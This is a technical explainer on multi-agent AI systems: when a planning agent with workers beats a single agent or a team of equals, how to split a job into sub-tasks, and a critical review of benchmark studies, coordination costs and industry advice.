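# How a planning agent should split work among other AI agents

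## What a planning agent does and how agent teams are arranged

A planning agent, or planner, is an AI agent that divides a job among other AI agents, tracks their work and combines the results. An agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model reasons about the next step, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and repeats until the job ends or it reaches a limit on time or money. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts one model in one loop as a single agent, however many tools it calls and however often it reviews its own answers.

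Everything an agent reads and writes accumulates in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. Engineers measure that text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and AI companies charge by the token. Long jobs fill the window quickly. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the AI company's programming agent, every opened file, tangent and half-finished thought stays in the window, which slows responses and raises the bill.

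The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools and memory, and it can start further agents. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Martin and four colleagues at Anthropic describe a harness that ran a team of 1,000 agents. The team took 28.7 hours to reproduce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, starting from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results that an earlier project had already proved. The harness gave each agent an isolated virtual machine with a command line, a file editor and the proof-checking language Lean. A gateway carried the agents' requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database, where the agents claimed tasks and left notes for one another. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The instructions told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts,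 and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it when a task was unclear.

That lead is a planner, and its helpers are workers. A sub-task is one piece of the job, meant for one worker. Papers also call a planner a meta-agent, controller, orchestrator, coordinator or lead agent, and a worker a subagent or teammate.

*Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the planner two main duties: breaking a request into sub-tasks that a single agent can handle, and matching each sub-task to a suitable agent. The plan is a list of sub-tasks, each paired with the agent assigned to it. One of the paper's examples is a question about how much tin must be added to 100 kg of copper to lower the mixture's melting point to 800 °C. A planner could have one agent with a search engine look up the melting point of tin, another look up that of copper, and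 a third that can write and run code do the calculation. The answers are then combined into one reply.

Starting a worker is technically simple. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Code to change how a blog highlights edits to its chapters. The agent first started a subagent with a written prompt telling it to find the code that draws the comparison view, including templates, Python, JavaScript and styles, and to search three named folders. For the main agent, this is much like any other tool call, in which it sends text and later receives text back.

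### Why copies of one model divide the work

A human team divides its work partly because its members know different things. Copies of one language model have the same training, so much of the case for using a team of them depends on what each copy has in its context window.

The most obvious reason to use several agents is speed, because they can work at the same time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, in a shared codebase. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000 in model use. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system kernel.

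A worker also starts with a fresh context window. It can read forty files to find one function and report only that function, which keeps the other thirty-nine files out of the main agent's context. This saves money and may also protect the quality of the main agent's work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reviews the evidence that models do worse as their context fills. In one cited test, eleven of thirteen models fell below half their short-text score at 32,000 tokens. In another, accuracy dropped with length even when the model had located the relevant passage. The models in the first test included GPT-4o, which newer systems have long since overtaken, and the decline varies between tasks and models, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its present size.

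Workers can also differ in their tools and models. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends subagents partly as a way to enforce limits. For example, a worker that searches files doesn't need to be able to change them. Mixing models matters most when agents check or vote on each other's answers, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

A planning agent can also start a separate agent to check finished work, because that agent sees the work and the requirements without the long reasoning that led to any error. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. One agent produces a result, and a second accepts it or returns it with specific objections. They repeat this until the work passes or they reach a limit on rounds. According to the same guide, a checker told only to decide whether the output is good will approve almost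 anything.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that large firms too often give each department its own subagent, so the system ends up copying the organisation chart. It also reports that a single agent frequently did better in several business deployments.

### What a message leaves out

A new worker has only its brief: the instructions, context, tools and permissions that come with its sub-task. Anything else it needs from another agent's context window must be sent as a message, which is usually far shorter than the material it is based on. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss of information a "coordination tax". The messages also add coordination overhead, which is the extra turns, tokens and time needed to write and read them.

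Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state the loss in the terms of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context in front of a single agent, and $M$ a message that an agent writes from $C$. Since $M$ comes entirely from $C$, it cannot reveal more about $Y$ than $C$ does:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here the mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much seeing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. An ideal single agent therefore never does worse than the team, because it could always write $M$ for itself, ignore everything else, and decide as the team would have.

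Real agents fall short of ideal readers, however, and *PACE* (2026) gives two conditions that the argument needs. The team and the single agent must use the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent must reason as well over a long context as over a short one. The evidence on filling windows makes the second condition look doubtful. The inequality also assumes that $C$ already holds everything, so it doesn't cover workers that search different sources in parallel and bring in text that was never in any one window.

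Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, connect the loss to the benefit. They prove that if messages could be of any length, a team could reproduce any single agent exactly, simply by passing on the whole context each time. Once the job has been split in a given way, then, the difference between a team and one agent comes from what the messages leave out. Leaving things out helps when

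$$\text{context removed} > \beta \times \text{relevant information lost}$$

where $\beta$ stands for the ability of the model that receives the message. A weak model gains from a short, clean message because clutter confuses it. A strong one can find what it needs in the clutter, so it gains less from the cleaning and suffers more from an omission. Since $\beta$ is a stand-in for capability and nobody reads it off a model beforehand, the inequality is better at explaining a result than at forecasting one.

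Anchan and Sen illustrate the same tradeoff with numbers they chose to be plausible. In their example, an agent checks one ledger transaction per step, and each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. They assume that the chance of failing a step starts at about 1 percent and rises to 5 percent by the twenty-second transaction and 19 percent by the hundredth. Handing over to a fresh agent with a short summary brings the risk back down near its starting point, but adds about a 2 percent chance of failure at the handover. With these numbers, dividing the work is worthwhile for a long ledger but not for a very short one. Different numbers would change how long a ledger must be to be worth dividing.

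### Who may talk to whom

Kim and colleagues sort agent systems by which agents may exchange messages. The following totals are for links among four agents, where a link is a pair of agents that can message each other directly.

| Arrangement | Who may exchange messages | Links among four agents | Names in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nobody, since there is only one | 0 | Single-agent system |
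| Independent agents | Nobody; software collects the four outputs at the end | 0 | Independent, ensemble |
| Planner-led team | The planner with each of three workers | 3 | Hierarchical, centralised |
| Team of equals | Every agent with every other | 6 | Flat, decentralised |
| Planner-led team whose workers also talk | The planner with each worker, and some or all workers with each other | 4 to 6 | Hybrid |

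Independent agents are the simplest form of team. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the final step only joins the agents' outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote, so an error in any output ends up in the result.

A team of $n$ agents has $n-1$ communication links if each worker talks only to the planner, and $n(n-1)/2$ if the agents are equals who all talk to each other. For four agents, the totals are 3 and 6; for a thousand, they are 999 and 499,500. The drawback of having fewer links is that anything one worker needs to tell another must go through the planner. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns gives the example of a code review in which the security worker finds a flaw in the login system that also matters to the architecture worker. The security worker reports the flaw to the planner, which must recognise that it matters to the architecture worker and pass it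 on. This takes two messages where equals would need one, and important details can be lost each time the finding is summarised.

A team of equals has no central planning agent, and no agent is responsible for noticing when two others are doing the same work. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built teams of this kind in one experiment. The baseline prompt simply told groups of agents to form teams and work with each other on a text-based fantasy game. Each group had a shared forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours.

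Letting a planner's workers talk to each other is a compromise between the two. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a lead agent that delegates research, debugging and building to teammates, which work in parallel and coordinate with each other. If every pair of workers can talk, a planner and three workers have six links, the same number as a team of four equals, but the planner directs the work. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is steering what agents do. In a planner-led team, the planner steers by splitting the job and monitoring progress, whereas equals steer and exchange findings in the same conversation.

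Link counts are therefore only a rough description of a team. They are a poor guide to overhead, since Kim and colleagues measured slightly more of it in planner-led teams than in teams of equals, despite planner-led teams having fewer links. They are also less accurate when agents share a store. The Fermat team nominally had one lead and 999 links, but any helper could leave a note in the database for the others to read, which puts the team closer to the last row of the table than to the third.

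### Three questions that studies run together

Arguments about agent teams often go wrong because an answer to one of these questions passes for an answer to another:

1. Does a team beat one agent?
2. Does a planner-led team beat a team of equals?
3. Does a good split of the job beat a bad one?

Comparing a team with a single agent is hard because the team usually uses more computation. Anchan and Sen point to a mathematical argument for teams in which several agents attempt every step while the single agent gets one attempt. Any advantage for the team could come partly from the extra attempts, and the single agent might have gained as much from trying again or thinking longer. Kim and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons for changing the prompts and tools along with the arrangement of agents. Their own experiments keep the prompts and tools the same and match the computing budget.

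When a planner-led team outperforms a single agent, that alone doesn't show that the planner helped. The gain might come from parallel work alone, and a team of equals, or even four independent agents, might have done as well. To test whether the planner helped, an experiment has to compare teams of similar size and budget that differ in who directs the work.

The quality of the split can matter more than the differences found in both comparisons. Anchan and Sen cite a study in which six automated methods of building agent teams nearly always did worse than simply sampling several answers and taking the most common one. But on one task with a great deal of context, where the automated teams also failed, an expert-designed split raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

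Yu and colleagues show how to separate the effect of splitting a job from the effect of using several agents. They run one agent on the whole job, then one agent that follows a planner's list of sub-tasks within a single context, and finally separate workers that follow the same list and pass each other short messages. Any change in results between the first two runs comes from the list, and any further change in the third comes from dividing the context.

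These distinctions also matter in practice. Suppose a web shop wants to replace its payment library, the code it uses to charge cards and issue refunds. Several parts of the shop depend on the old library, and all of them have to work with the new one before the shop can switch. If four agents did this job badly, the cause could be using a team at all, having no planner, or how the planner divided the work.

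## Choosing between one agent, a planner with workers and a team of equals

Kim and colleagues have made the most systematic comparison of the five arrangements so far. They ran 260 configurations, each with one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI (GPT-5 in three sizes), Google (from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5).

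The teams were small. A planner had three workers and could send them out for up to five rounds, with three steps per worker in each round. A team of equals had three agents that debated for three rounds, also with three steps each per round. Another arrangement had three agents working independently, and a single agent working alone could take ten steps. In the mixed arrangement, a planner's workers could also exchange a limited number of messages. The researchers did not tune the prompts for any model or arrangement, so either a planner or a single agent might do better with carefully written prompts.

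### Scores by benchmark

The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change when a team did the same tasks. A change of +80.8%, for example, means the average rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The last column is the planner-led team's score minus the equals' score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Planner-led team | Team of equals | Planner-led, workers also talk | Planner minus equals |
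|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% | +2.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts spread over many web pages) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – | −2.8 |
| Workbench (email, calendar and customer records) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% | −4.3 |
| Plancraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% | −5.0 |
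| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% | +1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% | −4.4 |

The planner-led team scored higher than the team of equals on finance questions and bug fixing, and lower on the other four benchmarks. No gap exceeds five points, and on bug fixing the planner's lead is only two tasks out of 180. A simple average over the six rows is 46.1% for the equals, 45.5% for one agent and 44.0% for the planner-led team. These results are too close to show whether planners beat equals in general. The difference between the two is small compared with the difference between tasks such as finance questions and Minecraft recipes. Only independent agents did clearly worse, averaging about 38%.

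The planner did seem to prevent some kinds of mistake. Kim and colleagues counted how often agents overlooked something they had already established. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for equals and 8.3% for planner-led teams. The team types ranked in the same order for contradictions. Misunderstandings between agents affected 1.8% of planner-led runs and 3.2% of runs by equals, but 12.4% of runs in which a planner's workers could also talk to each other. A planner that reviews its workers' output may therefore catch slightly more mistakes than a debate among equals, although planner-led teams didn't score better overall.

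### Jobs that split and jobs that don't

Teams did best on the finance questions. In one record, a single agent searched the web for merger news and found only surface coverage. It then searched the company's regulatory filings without getting far into them, and spent turns three to seven following one lead after another. A planner split the same kind of question among three workers. One took regulation and news, another took the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and the planner combined what they found.

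Most of the benefit seems to have come from this parallel coverage. On finance questions, independent agents that never exchanged messages gained about 20 points over the single agent, while the planner-led team gained 28. The planner and the messages together therefore account for at most eight of the team's 28 points.

Plancraft had the opposite result. A single agent needed three turns to craft a diorite wall. It looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid), moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The planner split this job into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the wall. But looking up the recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory, so only the crafting worker had anything useful to do. Messages between the agents used up budget that the team needed for the task.

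The budget may have made the Plancraft results worse than they would be in practice. Across the study, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while three independent agents took 11.4 between them, or fewer than four each. If an item takes seven moves in a fixed order, three agents with four moves each can't finish it, which would explain part of the 70% fall. A real worker could usually continue until its piece was done, though splitting the wall into three sub-tasks would still be pointless.

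Difficulty alone doesn't account for the contrast. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and finance (0.407) and Plancraft (0.419) came out almost equal. They also estimated how much the agents' messages reduced uncertainty about whether an attempt would succeed. On finance questions, the reduction averaged 1.4 bits in successful attempts and 0.4 bits in failed ones, and it rose with the team's advantage over a single agent. They found no reliable relationship on Plancraft, as one would expect if the agents had little to tell each other.

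### The 45 percent rule

Kim and colleagues turned their results into a rule for choosing an arrangement. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, a single agent's score on the same task and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms determine when extra agents should help:

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P) \times N$$

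Here $P$ is the single agent's score and $N$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both in standard deviations from their averages. The bracket turns negative once $P$ exceeds $0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, a score of about 45%. Adding agents should help below that score, but above it the single agent leaves too little room for improvement to make up for what is lost to coordination.

The paper applies its full formula to three example tasks. It recommends a single agent for a planning task with four tools, on which one agent scores 57%, and a planner-led team for an analysis task with five tools, on which one agent scores 35%. The simple threshold leads to the same choice for both tasks.

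A business task with 16 tools is an exception to the threshold. One agent already scores 63% on it, so the threshold favours using one agent, but the paper recommends a team of equals, arguing that the benefits of parallel work and duplicated effort outweigh the overhead. The gain is 3.5 points on Workbench, and elsewhere the paper interprets its regression as evidence that many tools make teams less worthwhile. It would be unwise to build a team based on this example.

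The threshold also doesn't distinguish the benchmarks below it where a planner helps from those where it doesn't. One agent scores between 32% and 35% on finance questions, web research and command-line jobs. Adding a planner raised the finance score by 81%, barely changed the web research score and lowered the command-line score by 19%. Knowing whether each job splits into independent parts would have been much more useful for predicting these changes than knowing the single agent's score.

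The statistical support for the 45% effect is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Kim and colleagues call the effect their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004, which accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. But that p-value belongs to the coefficient for the single agent's score alone, which shows that teams tend to do well on tasks that one agent does well on. Whether the benefit of a team shrinks as that score rises depends on a different coefficient, the −0.236 in the formula, which has a p-value of 0.105 under the same calculation. The 0.040 is not distinguishable from zero either, so the exact position of the threshold is uncertain even if a threshold exists.

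The full regression has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation in scores not used to fit it. A much simpler version, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors add very little.

Its record at picking the best arrangement looks better, with 87% correct on held-out configurations from the same benchmarks, against 20% for guessing. But the researchers also tried the formula on three newer models doing web research, and it recommended the mixed arrangement for all three. That was wrong every time:

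| Model | One agent | Planner-led team | Team of equals | Planner-led, workers also talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The planner with workers and the team of equals do equally well with one model, the team of equals does better with another, and the planner does better with the third. All three models are also now out of date. If the 45% rule holds, more jobs will pass the threshold as models improve, and fewer will suit teams, though people also give better models harder jobs.

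Another check used SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each combination had only 20 tasks, however, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 20 points either way, and "a team" meant whichever of the four teams had done best. (The paper also counts eight models on each of these benchmarks while listing scores for nine.)

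Small samples cause a further problem here. If a single agent is unlucky on its 20 tasks, its score drops and the team's apparent gain rises. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, work out the size of this effect. Let $\beta$ be the true change in a team's gain as the single agent's ability rises, and let $\lambda$ be the share of variation in single-agent scores that reflects real ability and not luck. When luck affects the two systems independently, the slope that a researcher measures tends towards

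$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

This is negative even when $\beta$ is zero. Teams will therefore appear, to some extent, to help weak agents most whenever the same noisy score is both the predictor and the baseline. In Yang and Shi's simulations, a check of 16 combinations with 20 tasks each would get the direction right 60% of the time with no real relationship, and 74% of the time with a fairly strong one. Getting 15 out of 16 right is better than either, but it is weak evidence for a threshold at 45%.

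### What the teams spent

Kim and colleagues report that they matched the computing budget across arrangements, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. This seems to contradict the coordination overhead they report, which was 58% for independent agents, 263% for teams of equals, 285% for planner-led teams and 515% for the mixed arrangement.

Overhead here is measured in turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns and a planner-led team took 27.7, which is 285% more. Each had the same 4,800 tokens, so the single agent could spend about 670 tokens per turn and the team about 170. Having fewer tokens for each turn may help explain why teams do worse on tasks that need long chains of reasoning.

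But the paper's token figures don't fit that reading. Planner-led teams and single agents had almost the same success rate, yet the single agent achieved 67.7 successes for a given number of tokens and the planner-led team 21.5, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also suggest that the team used more, since a planner's workers could take 45 steps between them and a single agent only ten. Perhaps the researchers matched the tokens spent on reasoning and didn't count messages and repeated context. Yang and Shi found no description of a token limit that the software enforced during each attempt.

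If the budgets really were equal, the 28-point gain on finance questions is strong evidence for dividing such questions among agents. If the team used three times the tokens, a single agent with the same allowance might have closed some of the gap by searching for longer. The team's losses on Plancraft would also look even worse, because it would have used more tokens to achieve less.

The paper's error amplification figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, but they are easy to mistake for a count of wrong answers. Amplification was 17.2 times with independent agents, 7.8 with equals, 5.1 in the mixed arrangement and 4.4 with a planner. When Kim and colleagues divide a team's failure rate by the single agent's, they get between 1.1 and 1.3. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so a developer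 who expects 17 times as many failures without a planner will greatly overestimate the risk.

Tran and Kiela's experiments, which accompany their argument about lost information, controlled token use more tightly. As Yang and Shi summarise them, a single agent could use a fixed number of thinking tokens, while five kinds of team had to divide the same number among their agents. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent was best or tied for best across four models at every token limit except the smallest. This is good evidence that splitting a chain of reasoning gains nothing by itself, but weaker evidence about research such as the finance questions.

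### When the customer reveals the job piece by piece

Yang and Shi then applied the 45% rule to customer service, using a benchmark called τ²-bench. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written company policy and changes records in a database. The tasks cover an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and in the telecom tasks the customer also has to operate a device.

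One study compared a single agent with a planner and two workers. Only the planner talked to the customer, while one worker had sole access to the tools and the other answered questions about the policy. The researchers left out teams of equals because a customer needs one agent to talk to, and any way of arranging that would have affected the result. Six models from three families handled about 7,950 conversations. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand.

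The single agent had no token limit. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation on the same kind of task. This limit counted only the tokens that agents wrote. In a pilot, the single agent had read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so the team would have used up most of a limit on total tokens by reading the same prompts several times.

Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 and tied in one. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. According to the rule, a team should have helped in the two combinations where a single agent clearly scored below 45%. The team did worse in both, scoring 19.3% against the single agent's 32.7% in one and 12.0% against 34.0% in the other. The rule predicted the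 direction correctly in 10 of 12 clear cases, but always preferring one agent would have been correct in all 12.

About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations where the team ran out of tokens. The worst case was Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, where a single agent scored 91.3% and the team 10.7%. To test whether more tokens would have helped, Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three combinations at or below 45%. One team then matched the single agent but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. Another still trailed by 10 points, and the third, which had already tied with the limit in place, tied again.

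The study prominently reports a serious flaw. Its plan required the worker with the tools to carry out at least 90% of the planner's orders to change a record exactly as written, but the worker did so for only 25%. The planner had never seen the tool definitions, so 13% of its orders named a tool that didn't exist and 19% used the wrong names for a tool's inputs. The worker refused or diverted another 41%. The study's plan called for a fix and a complete rerun. Showing the planner the tool definitions raised the share carried out as written to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers did not rerun the main experiment.

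Yang and Shi treat the garbled orders as one of the drawbacks of dividing work. That seems to excuse a flaw in the experiment, since a developer can prevent many of these errors by giving the planner a list of tools. The 28-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of what a competent planner-led team would lose. The direction of the result is more believable, because the uncapped teams didn't beat the single agent either.

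In a further test, one agent wrote a plan, reviewed it and then acted, all in a single context window and under the team's spending limit. On the two telecom combinations below 45%, this agent scored 36.0% and 27.3%, close to the ordinary single agent's 34.0% and 32.7% and well above the team's 12.0% and 19.3%. Since planning did not cause the team's loss, the cause was either dividing the work or the missing tool definitions, which the planning agent could see.

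The team was also meant to prevent wrongful changes to the database, such as a refund that the policy forbids. Single agents made 55 such changes in 1,950 conversations and teams made 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But teams failed to make a necessary change in 268 cases, compared with 126 for single agents.

These results depend partly on which model plays the customer. When a different model did so, the team that had tied with the single agent led it by 10 points, a difference as large as some of the effects under study. The data are also too limited to determine whether a team's disadvantage grows as models improve, because the single agent was clearly below 45% in only two combinations and clearly above it in 10.

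Still, we would expect a planner to struggle with customer service. A finance question is complete when it arrives, but a customer supplies information a little at a time, so the planner can't list the sub-tasks at the start and may have to go back to its workers after every new message.

### Delegation, parallel attempts and broadcasting

Machine-learning engineering seems to suit a team better, because different agents can try different ideas. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested this in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* on 14 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. They started with a single coding agent, running the model GLM 5.2, with 24 hours and one graphics processor. They then added different forms of teamwork with the same time limit and machine.

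The table shows how often the result would have earned a medal. The middle column gives the rate for the entry the agents judged best, with its 95% interval. The right-hand column gives the rate if they had always picked the entry that was actually best.

| Arrangement | Medals with the agents' own choice | Medals with the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% (48.2–62.9) | 60.4% |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate to workers | 45.2% (38.1–54.8) | 47.0% |
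| Three agents working separately | 52.4% (42.8–61.9) | 60.7% |
| Three agents that broadcast messages to each other | 33.3% (23.8–40.5) | 53.0% |

No team did better than the single agent. Delegation had a lower average than the single agent, but their intervals overlap, so delegating may have done no harm. The three broadcasting agents did clearly worse. Much of their loss came from how they chose their final entries, since their best entries would have won medals 53% of the time but the ones they picked won only 33%. The same agents without messages almost matched the single agent, so the messages seem to have been the problem in this experiment, although it's unclear from the results what was wrong with them.

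This test is demanding for teams because the three agents had to share one processor. Working in parallel gave them no extra computing power, and they may have slowed each other down. A company that can give each worker its own machine faces a different choice. The intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on these 14 competitions, and results might differ for other kinds of engineering. Brilliantov and colleagues leave open how best to coordinate strong agents.

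The study also compared the single agent with four published systems that add more elaborate components, some of them for coordinating several agents. With GLM 5.2, the single agent won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions and the best of the other systems in 47.1%. None of the four was significantly better than the single agent with any of the strongest models. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of them had a slightly higher average, which suggests that weaker models benefit more from having their work organised for them. By far the largest improvement in the study came from letting the model run commands and edit files itself, instead of having software run its code and pass back any errors.

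However, the single agent cost about $12 per competition in model use, while one of the systems that regularly starts afresh cost about $2. An agent that works in one session for 24 hours sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. In this case the computing hardware cost more than either, at $24 to $85 per run, but on other jobs the difference in model costs could determine which design to choose.

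### Folding workers back into one agent

Anthropic's advice to business customers has moved in the same direction. In October 2026 it recommended that companies consider merging routers, planners and specialist subagents into one main agent. The merged agent loads "skills", which are written instructions, only when a task calls for them, so it doesn't need one enormous prompt that covers everything.

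One of the company's customers had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single public service, which made it hard to keep a consistent tone, and each handover made people wait. Anthropic also says it often sees proposals that combine a component that classifies the request, a fixed series of reasoning steps, separate categories of user, separate branches for recommendations, and a planner on top. It usually replies that one clear prompt, four or five simple tools for fetching data, and firm checks on the output would cover most of the need.

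*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article about the advice, adds that one unnamed customer measured roughly twice the speed after such a change. It also lists three problems that arise when several departments build subagents separately: subagents overlap with nobody responsible for them, each department adds its own rules to the shared prompt until the rules conflict, and every department tests its own piece while nobody measures the final result.

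Anthropic would keep subagents in three situations:

- A single agent measurably gets worse because its context has become too full.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

Anthropic's advice is based on experience with customers, for which it has published few figures, so the advice carries less weight than a controlled experiment. But Anthropic sells tokens, and teams use more of them, so it has little short-term reason to recommend smaller teams. It also still uses a planner-led team for its own research system. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier posts from makers of coding agents that make the same argument, OpenHands's *Don't Sleep on Single-Agent Systems* (2024) and Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025).

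The parallel-task case fits the finance results well. The case about tools fits the evidence less well, because Kim and colleagues found signs that teams become less efficient as they get more tools. A developer whose agent keeps picking the wrong tool could first try showing it fewer tools at a time.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Give one agent good tools and run it on a few dozen real examples of the job. Record its score, cost and time, and keep the failures. If the results are good enough, there is no need for a team.
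2. Read the failures. An agent that ran out of time or room, or covered too few sources, may benefit from help. An agent that made a mistake in a chain of dependent steps probably won't, even if its score is far below 45%.
3. Try to write down the pieces of the job before the work begins. If most of them can proceed without each other's results, a team is worth testing. If the pieces only become clear along the way, as in a conversation with a customer, keep one agent in charge and let it start a worker for the occasional self-contained errand.
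4. Use a planner when the pieces have to fit together into one product, or when only one agent should speak to a customer. Equals are worth trying on an open-ended search, where one agent's discovery may change where the others should look. The measured differences between the two are small enough that convenience can decide.
5. Compare the team with a single agent that may spend the same number of tokens, counting the team's messages. Use many more than 20 examples, since a sample of that size can't reliably detect a difference of ten points. A team that only equals the single agent's score can still be worth its cost if it finishes much sooner.

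## Breaking the job into sub-tasks

A planner's first job is to turn one request into several smaller ones. Li and colleagues write this step as a function. The planner $\mathcal{P}$ receives the request $Q$, the available agents $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of short descriptions $\mathcal{D}$ of what each agent can do. It returns $m$ pairs, each consisting of a sub-task $q_i$ and the agent $\mathcal{A}'_i$ that will carry it out:

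$$\mathcal{P}(Q,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{A}) = \{(q_i,\mathcal{A}'_i) : i = 1,\dots,m\}$$

The formula includes the descriptions because a good split depends on which workers are available. A sub-task that suits a worker with both a search engine and a code interpreter may be too much for a worker with only one of them.

### Three tests of a split

Li and colleagues judge a split by three tests. They illustrate these with the question of how much tin would lower the melting point of 100 kg of copper to 800 °C.

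- **Solvability:** at least one agent must be able to complete each sub-task on its own. An obvious first split has one sub-task for finding the melting points of tin and copper and another for the calculation. But the search agent writes one short query per sub-task, and a query about two metals may not return a good answer for either. Giving each metal its own lookup solves the problem.
- **Completeness:** every important detail of the request must appear in at least one sub-task. The calculating agent never sees the original question, so it can't work out the amount of tin if its sub-task leaves out the 100 kg or the 800 °C.
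- **Non-redundancy:** no sub-task should repeat another or do something the request doesn't need. Looking up tin's boiling point would fail this test.

A split can pass all three tests and still give a wrong answer. The melting point of an alloy doesn't usually lie on a straight line between those of its ingredients, so this calculation needs a chart of how copper and tin behave when mixed, and no sub-task includes finding one. The tests compare the plan with the wording of the request and the list of agents, so they can't supply knowledge that the planner lacks.

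*Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) describes a planner for power equipment inspections with little knowledge of the field. It split single areas into several for no reason and ordered inspections of equipment that didn't exist.

### Checking the split before work starts

In AOP (agent-oriented planning), the system Li and colleagues built around these tests, the planner's first split is a draft. The planner receives the request and the agents' descriptions in one prompt. It then lists the sub-tasks, each with an agent, a reason for choosing that agent and the earlier sub-tasks whose results it needs. In the team's trials, splitting and assigning the work in a single step worked better than doing one after the other.

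The surest way to test solvability would be to have every agent try every sub-task, but five sub-tasks and four agents would already need 20 runs. AOP instead uses a small neural network to predict how well an agent would do, based on the text of the sub-task and the agent's description. To train it, Li and colleagues had agents answer sub-tasks and had a language model grade the answers for correctness, relevance and completeness. The grades combine into a score from 0 to 8. AOP also keeps a record of sub-tasks that each agent has completed successfully. What happens next depends on both:

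| Predicted score and past record | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| The chosen agent scores 5 or more | Keeps the pairing |
| The chosen agent scores too low, but another agent scores well | Gives the sub-task to the other agent |
| Even the best agent scores 1 or less | Replans the sub-task |
| The score is in between, and an agent has completed something similar | Rewords the sub-task to resemble the earlier one |
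| The score is in between, and nothing similar is on record | Splits the sub-task further |

The last two rows distinguish two causes of a doubtful score. If an agent has done similar work before, the problem is probably the wording, but if none has, the sub-task is probably too big.

A detector, a language model with its own prompt, covers the other two tests. It lists the important numbers, names and requirements in the request, checks that each appears in some sub-task, and looks for duplicates. In one of its examples, a plane that can carry 300 passengers flies full from Brazil to Nigeria and returns 75% full. The plan includes finding the number of passengers on each flight but leaves out the 300. Before adding the detector, Li and colleagues had only told the planner to avoid omissions and duplicates, and the plans for more than 15% of requests still contained at least one of these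 errors.

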